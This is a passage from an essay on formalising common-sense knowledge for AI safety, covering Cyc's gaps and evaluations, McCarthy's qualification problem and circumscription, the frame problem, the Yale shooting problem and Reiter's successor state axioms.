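Other mistakes also came from omissions. *Scientific American* reported in 1991 that Cyc had concluded that everyone was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everyone it had information about was. It lacked any statement that the people in its knowledge base were an unusual sample, or that two people are normally strangers. In 2003 *U.S. News & World Report* described a scenario that Cyc produced for an attack on the Hoover Dam, in which al-Qaeda had trained 1,000 dolphins to carry explosives. People can train dolphins,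 and a reservoir holds water, but Cyc presumably lacked the information that most dolphins live in the sea and that moving a thousand of them into the Nevada desert would be hard.

### What outsiders found

The best-known outside test was in 1994, when Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent two and a half hours with Cyc while one of its engineers supervised. Pratt was impressed by how well it detected inconsistencies between databases. He had also prepared a list of common-sense questions, but according to Finney (2001), who summarised Pratt's report on a mailing list, he and the engineer barely started on it because the questions were so obviously beyond the system.

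Finney's summary lists gaps in Cyc's knowledge base. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, because nobody had entered the rule that food and drink are normally separate categories. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had axioms that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but none connecting hunger with starvation.

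That last gap explains why Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc could not infer that people die without food. Going from "no food" to "death" takes at least three links, and the middle one was missing. The facts on either side were correct, but Cyc could not answer the question with them alone. When a knowledge base grows one assertion at a time, its owners can't easily see such gaps until someone asks a question that depends on the missing fact.

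Some of Pratt's questions failed for another reason. When Pratt asked "Can people run?", the system seemed to get lost searching its own contents. Pratt told Hiltzik that Cyc "didn't know what it knew", and Cycorp's programmers later said they had fixed the flaw. Counting Cyc's assertions would not have revealed this problem, and adding more could have made it worse.

Cyc did better in July 1998, when the Pentagon compared it with a dozen other AI systems. Each team received 300 pages of technical data to enter into its system, then had to answer complicated strategic questions. The comparison took place during High Performance Knowledge Bases, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which Cycorp took part. According to the company, Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined, but Hiltzik, who reports this claim, gives no scores. Finney thought the result was consistent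 with Pratt's. The test measured how well a trained team could enter new material and combine it, which Cycorp had practised for years, not whether Cyc already contained the everyday knowledge.

Outsiders also found Cyc hard to use. *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2010) examined ResearchCyc, the version licensed to researchers, and found that even a trained ontologist could easily spend several minutes choosing the right microtheory for an assertion. An average assertion took eight minutes in total, including this choice. The hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places.

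CycIC, a set of automatically generated questions for testing the common sense of other AI systems, later showed the public some of Cyc's contents. Ernest Davis, who co-wrote the container theory, reviewed its question templates in *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (Davis, 2020). One question he cites says that a Dodge has just passed its inspection and asks which part therefore has no problems. The choices include both the bumper and a tinted window. The expected answer is presumably the bumper, but a car with a broken window would fail the inspection too. Another question places a cinema in a graveyard, and another asks what "typically lasts" 60 seconds, with "changes of device state" among the choices. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge taxonomy of things with properties, and "a random collection of inference techniques".

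### Customers

Cycorp nevertheless found paying customers. By Lenat's account, about half its revenue in the decade to 2005 came from US government agencies, and in 2022 he said the company was profitable without government work. Its customers have included the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, Goldman Sachs and the Pentagon. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid it about $700,000 in 2003 as part of Project Halo, his attempt to build an AI science tutor.

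Published details exist for only a few of these projects. The fullest account concerns the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped researchers search heart surgery records from 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." (A pericardial window is a surgical opening in the sac around the heart.) Cyc broke the request into fragments of CycL, the doctor clicked on the ones that matched what they meant, and Cyc assembled them into a database query. It could then show the reasoning behind each answer. Cyc could not reliably pick the right fragments itself, so like MYCIN it relied on a competent human user.

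In 2001 Cycorp planned OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc that it hoped volunteers would extend. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis 2016) reports that OpenCyc's last release, in June 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, mostly taxonomic. Cycorp stopped distributing it in early 2017, explaining that people had confused it with the full Cyc. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 the company also took most of its technical documentation off the web, about when Lenat declared Cyc done and turned to selling it through a new firm, Lucid.

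Lenat died in 2023, and Cycorp continues to sell the system. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents it as an alternative to machine learning, which the company says finds correlations without causes and cannot explain its results. Liu wrote to ask who now leads the company, how large the knowledge base is and whether anyone has tested the system on public benchmarks, but received no reply.

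### Failure, or an unfinished detour

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. He thinks ordinary database and expert-system companies also do everything Cyc is known to have done commercially, and that nothing suggests common sense gave Cycorp an advantage. Many researchers already held a similar opinion. Davis wrote in 2016 that the field regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even specialists in knowledge representation mostly agreed. People who needed a source of everyday knowledge turned to Wikipedia or simpler resources, such as the dictionary-like database WordNet.

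Liu also questions the reasoning behind Cyc. Lenat held that translating English into logic takes common sense, as the two pens show, and that a neural network cannot acquire common sense from scratch. If so, neural networks should be bad at translating English into CycL. But in their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc did, and hoped that language models would do the translating.

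At least one of the two premises must be wrong. If networks can acquire common sense from text, nobody had to type it in first. If translation doesn't need common sense, Cyc could have started reading without millions of axioms. Either way, the reason for entering everything by hand before the machine could learn is gone, though hand-written axioms might still be useful for other purposes.

Cyc's defenders now make roughly that argument. Lenat and Marcus valued Cyc because people can inspect its premises and follow its reasoning, and they wanted to use it to check language models' output. Forbus used Cyc's knowledge in software for intelligence analysts, which Davis counts among the successful applications. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but treated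 how to encode it as a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, called Lenat's theory "quite plausible" and complained that a critic had dismissed Cyc without answering that theory.

Lenat accused his critics of "physics envy", the hope of finding a few elegant equations for thought, and Pratt did want researchers to concentrate on better reasoning instead of more facts. Lenat also replied that his critics had nothing better. That reply was stronger in 2002 than it is now, because systems that learn from text have gone far beyond anything Cyc demonstrated.

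### What one private project can prove

Even Liu's evidence comes largely from press reports, talks and old web pages, because outsiders have never had much access. In a Usenet thread, Goetz and Sandvik (1994) discussed using Cyc for interactive fiction. Goetz wrote that Cyc was free, but that users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and that its owners turned away anyone whose security they thought inadequate. He had asked for the forms about seven months earlier and never received them.

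Cyc would be hard to evaluate even with full access. Davis distinguished its *precision*, the share of its assertions that are true, from its *recall*, the share of the relevant knowledge it contains. He presumed that precision was close to 100% because people had written the assertions by hand. Measuring recall would require a list of what common sense includes, and no such list exists.

Davis proposed that evaluators take sample inferences and check whether Cyc contained the knowledge each one required. If it did and the inference still failed, they would find out whether the reasoning methods were too weak, the search took too long, or a wrong answer prevailed. If the knowledge was missing, they would measure how long an expert and an outsider each needed to add it without making other answers worse. Davis thought that four or five specialists could do this over about two years, each working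 for several months. The results would help considerably in distinguishing the limits of hand-coding from the limits of Cyc's search. Liu found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark.

No one ran a control, either. In 2019 Lenat said that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. These figures suggest a lot of reuse, but measuring how much work it saved would have required a second team to build the same search tool without Cyc. Some people who described themselves as former employees wrote online that simpler database software might have achieved much of the same result, and that programmers often hand-built answers that Lenat believed Cyc had inferred. Liu treats these comments as unverified rumours.

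Cyc's record is good evidence against the prediction that a few tens of millions of hand-written assertions would let Cyc learn the rest by reading. It is much weaker evidence about hand-coding in general, because a single company, with one leader and one language, made all the choices. It also provides little evidence about whether anyone can define a particular concept precisely, because Cyc's builders mostly did not attempt that.

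The gaps still matter for anyone formalising harm, because a safety proof needs recall as well as precision. Lenat told Hiltzik that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, killed its crew because nobody had told it that killing is worse than lying. "But we've told Cyc," he added. That axiom helps only if the program recognises that an action it is considering would kill someone. A program with the gap that Pratt found between hunger and starvation could plan to withhold somebody's food without deriving that the person would die, so the axiom would not rule out the plan.

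## The qualification problem and the endless list of conditions

One axiom connecting hunger with starvation could close the gap that Pratt found in Cyc, but other rules are much harder to finish. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other, and the boat must not leak. Adding all these conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

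John McCarthy explored the qualification problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each stage with three digits, for the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. If one missionary and one cannibal row across, the state becomes 220, and when the missionary brings the boat back it becomes 321. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a student's program can easily find the solution, which takes eleven crossings.

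McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either. You exclude bridges, so he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the solution, he complains that the boat might leak or have no oars. You rule out those problems too, and he suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

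Logically, he is right, because even a faithful translation of the puzzle into first-order logic leaves open whether there is a bridge. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add an axiom that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, because people solve the puzzle without being told this.

*A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (Tenenberg and Weber, 1992) separates two difficulties that the rowboat example combines. It uses another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. The first difficulty is that it may be impossible to list everything that could stop a car from starting. The second is that even with a complete list, a driver would still need to know that nothing on it is true this time, and people turn the key without checking the battery, the fuel pump or the tailpipe.

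### Why classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion

Adding more axioms doesn't solve this. A proof in classical logic stays valid when someone adds axioms, because it depends only on the ones it uses. Logicians call this *monotonicity*. If a program can prove that the boat will get across, it can still prove it after someone adds the fact that the boat has a hole. Whoever writes the rule can add the condition "and has no hole", but then the program can't use the rule to conclude that the boat will get across until it has proved that there is no hole.

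In a *nonmonotonic* logic, adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Ordinary databases work somewhat like this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system answers "no" when asked about direct flights from Detroit to Bologna because its data contains none, but adding one would change the answer. In 1980, three influential papers, including McCarthy's, gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form.

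### A boat, and then a leak

McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, assumes that the only exceptions are those the known facts require. He later expressed many everyday rules with a single predicate, Ab, short for "abnormal", which McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied mainly to birds. The same technique works for a boat called b. The symbol ¬ means "not", and Crosses(x) means that people can cross the river in x:

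```
(1)  ∀x [ Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Crosses(x) ]
(2)  Boat(b)
```

Ordinary deduction can't get from these axioms to Crosses(b), because nothing establishes that b is normal. Circumscription supplies the missing assumption. Let A(Ab, Crosses) stand for all the axioms joined together. The circumscribed theory is then:

```
A(Ab, Crosses) ∧ ∀p ∀q [ A(p, q) ∧ ∀x ( p(x) → Ab(x) )
                         → ∀x ( Ab(x) → p(x) ) ]
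```

Here p and q are any predicates that could replace Ab and Crosses. If the axioms remain true after the replacement and everything satisfying p is abnormal, the formula requires everything abnormal to satisfy p too. So no smaller set of abnormal things would fit the axioms.

To use the formula, let p be false of everything and q be true of everything. Axiom 1 stays true, because every boat satisfies q, and axiom 2 is unaffected. Nothing satisfies p, so it is trivially true that everything satisfying p is abnormal. The formula then implies that everything abnormal satisfies p, so nothing is abnormal. By axiom 1, people can cross in b.

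Now someone adds a leak:

```
(3)  Leaks(b)
(4)  ∀x [ Leaks(x) → Ab(x) ]
```

The earlier choice of p no longer works, because axiom 4 requires p to be true of anything that leaks, including b. The boat is therefore abnormal, so axiom 1 doesn't apply to it and the program can no longer derive Crosses(b), even though nobody edited axiom 1. The program also doesn't derive that crossing is impossible, which is reasonable, since a boat with a slow leak might still get across. An author who wanted that conclusion would have to add another axiom.

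A leaky boat may be normal in other ways, so McCarthy applied the predicate Ab ("abnormal") to particular aspects of a thing. In his theory of birds, objects normally can't fly, birds are an exception, and ostriches and penguins are exceptions to that exception. Each further kind of flightless bird requires two more axioms.

Whoever writes the axioms also has to choose which predicates can change when the program minimises abnormality. The boat example lets Crosses change. If Crosses had to stay fixed, the program could not rule out a situation in which the boat is abnormal and can't cross, because making the boat normal would change Crosses. But McCarthy found that if his theory also let the predicates for birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries change, minimising abnormality would imply that there were no birds.

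### What somebody still has to supply

Circumscription makes both halves of the problem easier. An author can state a general rule and add exceptions as people think of them, and the program can act without proving that each exception is absent.

But it can account only for the exceptions it has been given. Suppose the author adds axiom 3, that the boat leaks, but forgets axiom 4, that leaking boats are abnormal. The program would still conclude that people can cross in the boat. It would reach the same conclusion if the author remembered axiom 4 but nobody noticed the leak. McCarthy acknowledged that the correctness of such a conclusion depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account.

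Later researchers tried to reduce how much an author has to supply. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, Ginsberg and Smith associated each action with general constraints that could block it. A constraint such as "two solid objects cannot be in the same place" might block many actions without anyone listing them separately. This makes good use of the knowledge a program has, but somebody still has to supply the constraints.

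Some logics also have trouble with exceptions that an author has already entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a keyboard example: pressing "a" normally types an "a", but pressing it while holding down Alt moves the cursor. In default logic, another system from 1980, writing both as simple default rules leads to two acceptable sets of conclusions when someone presses "a" with Alt held down, one in which the cursor moves and one in which an "a" appears. Unlike Cyc, default logic has no built-in preference for the more specific rule.

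McCarthy described circumscription as "a rule of inference" in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life. By convention, a puzzle has no relevant objects except those it mentions and those that common sense implies, so someone solving a river-crossing puzzle can correctly conclude that there is no bridge. Someone who met six people beside a real river would treat that conclusion as a hypothesis and might look upstream for a bridge.

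McCarthy found similar conventions elsewhere. If you hire someone to build a birdcage and they leave off the top, you can refuse to pay, even if you never told them that your bird could fly. If you complain about paying for an unnecessary top because your bird is a penguin, a judge will say you should have mentioned that it was a penguin. People use these conventions to know which facts they have to mention, and the conventions work even if most of the birds in question can't fly.

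McCarthy noted that although science tries to use laws without exceptions, someone still has to judge whether a scientific model applies, which depends on whether it leaves out anything important. Engineers have to make this judgment when they prove something about a real system.

Circumscription can also lead to the wrong assumption when safety is at stake. In an addendum to the 1980 paper, McCarthy considered someone about to walk across railway tracks. Crossing is unsafe if a train *may* be coming, even without evidence of one, so assuming as few trains as possible would give a dangerous answer. One could instead assume that crossing is unsafe unless the facts require otherwise, but McCarthy suspected that this might not be completely satisfactory.

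A specification of harm can use the same cautious default by forbidding every case it leaves undecided. A missing axiom would then usually make the system too cautious instead of dangerous. But to show that any action is harmless, someone would have to write down sufficient conditions for harmlessness, and that list would be as endless as the one for the rowboat rule. Permitting only a narrow range of well-understood actions could keep the list manageable, but would make the system less useful.

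### What a probabilist would answer

In 1980 McCarthy gave two reasons against using probability to rule out a bridge in the story of the missionaries and cannibals. He didn't think the story had a meaningful probability, so he couldn't take seriously the probability of a bridge given that story. He also thought that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider bridges and sea monsters, let alone how likely these are. By 1984 he was more open to probabilities. He thought they would be fine "if we had the numbers", and that circumscription was for cases where people didn't have the numbers or found them inconvenient.

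A probabilist can reply that nobody needs to list the possibilities. In an example from Tenenberg and Weber, a car starts 95% of the time when someone turns the key. The other 5% covers dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and any cause nobody has thought of. New information can raise or lower the probability. The car starts only 70% of the time in cold weather, but 90% of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze.

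Probabilities also avoid the *lottery paradox*. It is reasonable to assume by default that any particular lottery ticket will lose, but applying this default to every ticket leads to the false conclusion that nobody will win. Similarly, a program that assumes the car will start each morning may conclude that it will always start and that owning jump leads is pointless. With probabilities, the doubt builds up, as it does over a long chain of Cyc's defaults. If each start is 95% likely and independent of the others, three successful starts in a row are only about 86% likely. This growing doubt matters a great deal for a system that takes millions of actions, each assumed harmless by default.

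This answer works well for cars because people have records of cars starting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1980s probabilistic programs were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic for many kinds of reasoning about uncertainty. But a frequency is only useful if the new case resembles the recorded ones. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which records to use the *reference class problem*. The 95% figure would be badly wrong on a morning when someone had put potatoes in tailpipes along the street. A new kind of AI system may have no relevant records, in which case McCarthy's complaint about the missing numbers applies again.

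### Adding an oar, a missionary or a bridge

McCarthy also wanted to know how easily a formal description could accommodate a change, a property he called *elaboration tolerance*. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy 2003), he tested it with about 20 variants of the missionaries puzzle. Each variant takes only an extra sentence or two to describe in English, and he wanted a logical language in which adding a sentence would also be enough.

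One variant puts an oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but a boat carrying two people needs both. A cannibal can cross alone to fetch the second oar, which leaves the original puzzle to solve, for a total of 13 crossings instead of 11. A logical formulation can handle this variant in the same way as the leak, with an added axiom that a crossing is abnormal if there are more people in the boat than oars. Amarel's three digits can't represent the variant because they have no place for oars.

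Other variants are harder to add. If there are four missionaries and four cannibals, a sentence giving the new numbers contradicts the old ones, so the author has to find and replace the relevant threes. In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. McCarthy could allow for this by changing the axiom about the boat's capacity so that it didn't count Jesus, but only because he knew exactly how he had written that axiom. He called this "education by brain surgery". An alternative axiom allowed Jesus to accompany any group that could cross. It didn't require changing the existing axioms, but it seemed like a cheat to McCarthy because it didn't mention walking on water.

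Tom Costello, who worked with McCarthy, suggested a subtler difficulty. The original puzzle could describe the boat as holding two people, or as holding one fewer than the number of missionaries. With three missionaries, the descriptions are equivalent. With four, the puzzle has no solution if the boat holds two, but everyone can cross if it holds three. Two definitions of harm could likewise agree on every case their writers considered, then disagree when circumstances changed.

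The version with four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-person boat is especially relevant to safety because the task is to prove that something cannot happen, in this case that everyone crosses safely. McCarthy explains that such a proof identifies a property that is true at the start but false once everyone has crossed, then shows that every possible move either preserves the property or gets a missionary eaten. A proof that an AI system never causes harm could have much the same structure, with harm in place of the far bank. But if there is a bridge, everyone can walk across, which is a move the proof doesn't cover. A safety proof would fail in the same way if it left out an action that leads to harm.

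McCarthy said he had not achieved his goal of a formalism as tolerant of elaboration as English and the knowledge people bring to it. He also made a mistake about the puzzle itself. He originally wrote that if the boat holds three, four of each can cross but not five. In 2003 he added a correction saying that the computer scientist Joohyung Lee had shown that five can.

Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, co-written by the same Lee, nevertheless lists this version as unsolvable. It has a solution in eleven crossings:

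1. Three cannibals cross and one returns.
2. Two cannibals cross and one returns.
3. Three missionaries cross, then one missionary and one cannibal return.
4. Three missionaries cross and one cannibal returns.
5. Three cannibals cross and one returns.
6. Two cannibals cross.

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The puzzle can be solved in eleven crossings, but Ishay and Lee's automated reasoner found no plan up to some fixed length. Either that length was less than eleven or the reasoner's rules were stricter than the puzzle's.

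*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found the opposite mistake in a well-known test of AI reasoning models. The test used a related river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a boat that holds three. The puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs, but the test included larger numbers, so some of its puzzles were impossible.

Ishay and Lee tested whether a language model could supply the axioms. The model translated each puzzle into a formal language for describing actions, and a symbolic program then searched for a plan. By their count, this gave correct results for 7 of the 17 versions without human help, and the others needed an average of 3.1 corrections each. Across these and 13 other puzzles, the model made 25 errors involving rules, and in 12 of them it had left out a necessary rule. It also added restrictions that weren't in the puzzles. For example, when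 only one missionary and one cannibal could row, it added a rule that the two rowers could not be in the boat together. The model dated from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

Newer models can still miss a condition that they can state when asked. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommended walking because it was so close, overlooking that the car has to be there too. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, selecting ones that a strong model had got wrong. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Because the questions were deliberately difficult, this figure doesn't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. In many of the failures the researchers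 examined further, the model could state the missing condition when they asked about it without the distracting task.

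## The frame problem and what an action leaves unchanged

The qualification problem concerns what must be true before an action for it to work. A program also has to infer what is true afterwards, including everything the action didn't affect. Someone who rows across a river assumes their name will be the same on the other bank. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term *frame problem* for the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing each fact separately.

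Logicians eventually found good solutions to the original frame problem. By then philosophers were using the same name for the wider problem of how anyone can tell which facts matter to what they are doing, which is still in dispute.

### A painted object in the garden

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the technical difficulty with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Logicians often write such examples in the *situation calculus*, a version of first-order logic in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. Each action gets an *effect axiom*:

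```
(1)  ∀x ∀c ∀s  Colour(x, c, Result(Paint(x, c), s))
(2)  ∀x ∀p ∀s  Position(x, p, Result(Move(x, p), s))
```

By axiom 1, painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and by axiom 2, moving it to a place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The object is then blue after the painting and in the garden after the move, but nothing follows about its colour in the garden. Both axioms would still be true in a world where moving an object always turned it green, so we can't derive from them that the object is still blue.

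The direct remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which state what each action leaves alone:

```
(3)  ∀x ∀c ∀p ∀s [ Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, Result(Move(x, p), s)) ]
(4)  ∀x ∀p ∀c ∀s [ Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, Result(Paint(x, c), s)) ]
```

Now the program can derive that the object in the garden is blue, but this approach requires a large number of axioms. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a theory with M actions and N properties needs nearly M × N frame axioms. A theory with 100 actions and 200 properties would cover only a tiny fraction of everyday life, but it has 20,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes three properties, the author has to write 300 effect axioms and 19,700 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, double the count because a false statement also has to stay false, which brings the total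 close to 40,000. Their examples of actions that don't affect an object's colour include making linguini, walking the dog and electing a new prime minister.

Many frame axioms also have exceptions. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, so axiom 3 is false as it stands. An author would have to find and qualify such axioms among thousands of others.

### The law of inertia

A single default could replace all of them: things stay as they are unless something changes them. AI researchers call this the *common sense law of inertia*. McCarthy wrote it with Ab, the predicate for abnormality that he used for birds, and relied on circumscription to keep abnormalities to a minimum:

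```
∀f ∀a ∀s [ Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s)) ]
```

Here f is a fact that can change, such as "the object is blue". Ab(f, a, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to performing a in s, so the default doesn't apply to it. Nothing in the axioms makes colour abnormal when someone moves an object, so the object stays blue.

Many researchers assumed that this would work, but few had checked what followed from such a rule. Hanks and McDermott (1986) did so in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, using a story about a gun. Their example became known as the *Yale shooting problem*, after their university, and a longer paper followed in 1987.

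### Two ways for the story to end

A man is alive in situation S0. Someone loads a gun, which leads to S1, waits for a while (S2), and shoots him (S3). Hanks and McDermott used four axioms:

```
(1)  Holds(Alive, S0)
(2)  ∀s  Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
(3)  ∀s [ Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s)) ]
(4)  the law of inertia
```

By axiom 3, shooting a loaded gun kills the man, which is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. No axiom covers waiting, so everything should stay the same during the wait. The gun should still be loaded when it is fired, and the man should die.

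To see what circumscription makes of this, logicians look at *models*, complete descriptions of how things could go in which every axiom is true. A model is *minimal* if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. This story has two kinds of minimal model:

| | After loading (S1) | After waiting (S2) | After shooting (S3) | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead, gun loaded | The shot ends the man's life |
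| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive, gun unloaded | The wait unloads the gun |

(The gun stays loaded after the fatal shot only because the axioms leave out that firing empties it.)

We get the intended model by starting at S0 and assuming at every step that nothing abnormal happens. The man stays alive and the gun stays loaded until the shot, when axiom 3 forces an abnormality. We get the unintended model by starting from the end and assuming that the shot is not abnormal and the man survives it. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by the law of inertia something abnormal must have happened to it during the wait.

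Every model has to contain some abnormality. If the man lives until the shot, either the gun is still loaded and kills him, or it has become unloaded for no known reason. If he dies earlier, that is abnormal too. Circumscription prefers one model to another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here each model has one abnormality, and they are different, so circumscription prefers neither. Counting abnormalities wouldn't help either, since the totals are equal.

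A program can derive only what is true in every minimal model. It can conclude that the man is alive after the wait, but not whether he is alive at the end of the story.

People prefer the intended model because they assume that things carry on normally from the beginning, so any abnormality comes as late as possible. Circumscription at the time could not express this preference, because it compared sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occurred. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in two other nonmonotonic logics. It also arises in the example of the painted object, once someone adds the rule that nothing can be in two places at once. In one minimal model, the object leaves the house while someone is painting it, so the later move involves no abnormality.

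Other researchers quickly proposed logics that could prefer late abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott replied that this gave up the original hope that one general-purpose logic would produce sensible conclusions in any subject. Researchers were now deciding which conclusions were sensible and then designing a formula to match. Preferring late abnormalities isn't always right, either. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

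The theory had only four axioms, and its authors knew what conclusion they wanted from it, but they had to work through the models to discover that the conclusion didn't follow. A set of axioms about harm would be far larger, and reading it would be a poor way to find out what it implied. The mistake here was at least a cautious one, because the program reached a weak conclusion instead of a false one.

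### One axiom for each property

The best-known repair doesn't use defaults at all. Raymond Reiter published it in 1991, building on work by others, in a paper whose title called it "a simple solution (sometimes)". Brachman and Levesque explain how it works. For each changeable property F, the author collects every way an action can make F true into one condition, and every way an action can make it false into another. The author then assumes that these lists are complete. The result is a *successor state axiom*:

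```
∀a ∀s [ F(Result(a, s)) ↔ MakesTrue(a, s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬MakesFalse(a, s) ) ]
```

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. For the gun, this time with the realistic detail that firing empties it, the axioms are:

```
∀a ∀s [ Loaded(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ ( Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot ) ]
∀a ∀s [ Alive(Result(a, s))  ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬( a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s) ) ]
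```

Nothing in the story brings anyone to life, so the second axiom has no condition for making Alive true. By the first axiom, the gun is loaded in S1 because the action was Load, and it is still loaded in S2 because it was loaded before and waiting is not shooting. By the second axiom, the man is alive in S1 and S2, since neither loading nor waiting is shooting. The gun is loaded when it is fired, so he is not alive in S3. The axioms rule out the model in which he survives, because in that model the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which contradicts the first axiom.

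This is ordinary first-order logic, and it is much shorter. The theory with 100 actions and 200 properties now needs 200 successor state axioms in place of its 300 effect axioms and 19,700 frame axioms. The new axioms still cover all 300 effects, an average of 1.5 each. The theory also needs an axiom for each action stating when someone can perform it, and statements that differently named actions are different. There are 4,950 pairs of actions, but a program can generate those statements.

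Brachman and Levesque note that the basic version covers only one agent acting alone, one action at a time, with no hidden events and no gradual processes such as a bath filling with water. Actions must also have definite results, so an author can't use the required form to say that tossing a coin makes either "heads" or "tails" true. They add that extensions deal with many of these limits.

### The spoon in the cup

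Actions also have indirect effects, and accounting for them is the *ramification problem*. A successor state axiom for position might be:

```
∀x ∀p ∀a ∀s [ Position(x, p, Result(a, s)) ↔
              a = Move(x, p) ∨ ( Position(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃q a = Move(x, q) ) ]
```

Suppose a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it from the cupboard to the table. The robot performed no separate action to move the spoon, so the program can prove that the spoon is still in the cupboard, which is false.

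An author could add a rule that an object also moves when someone moves a thing it is inside. But that rule doesn't cover the shirt of a person who walks into a room, because the person is inside the shirt. A neater approach would be to state a general law about things that travel together and have the program derive the consequences. That law has to override inertia, which would otherwise leave the spoon and the shirt behind.

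The override is harder to write than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and AI gives the example of a car whose engine runs whenever the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. Logically, the same law can also be put the other way round: an engine that stays silent with the ignition on must have a dead battery. A mechanic might use the second version to explain why a car won't start. But suppose a driver turns the key in a car with a good battery. The engine was off, and by inertia it might stay off, in which case the battery must have just died. In ordinary logic, that outcome satisfies the law just as well as the engine starting.

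People reject it because turning the key causes the engine to run, while a silent engine doesn't cause the battery to die. The "if" of first-order logic doesn't capture that difference, so researchers including Hudson Turner built logics that represent causes explicitly. In Turner's version, every fact must have a cause. It may be a direct or indirect effect of an action, or it may continue something that already had a cause. Nothing causes the battery to die, so the logic rules out that outcome.

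Lifschitz describes another approach in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Reiter proposed a default rule for inertia in 1980. It looked unpromising after the Yale shooting problem, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different default. In 1987 researchers noticed that rules in Prolog, which treats a statement as false when it fails to prove it, worked much like Reiter's defaults. Prolog rules also work in only one direction. A program can infer from "the gun is loaded and someone fires it" that the man dies, but it can't use that rule to infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded, and the unintended ending depended on that second inference.

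By 2001 a program based on this approach, the RCS Advisor, could check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. One of its rules was a law of inertia for the signals on wires. Its programmers stated only the direct effect of flipping a switch, that the switch changes position, and the program worked out the indirect effects from a description of the equipment. Lifschitz explains that the programmers chose defaults because extending Reiter's later method to indirect effects isn't straightforward.

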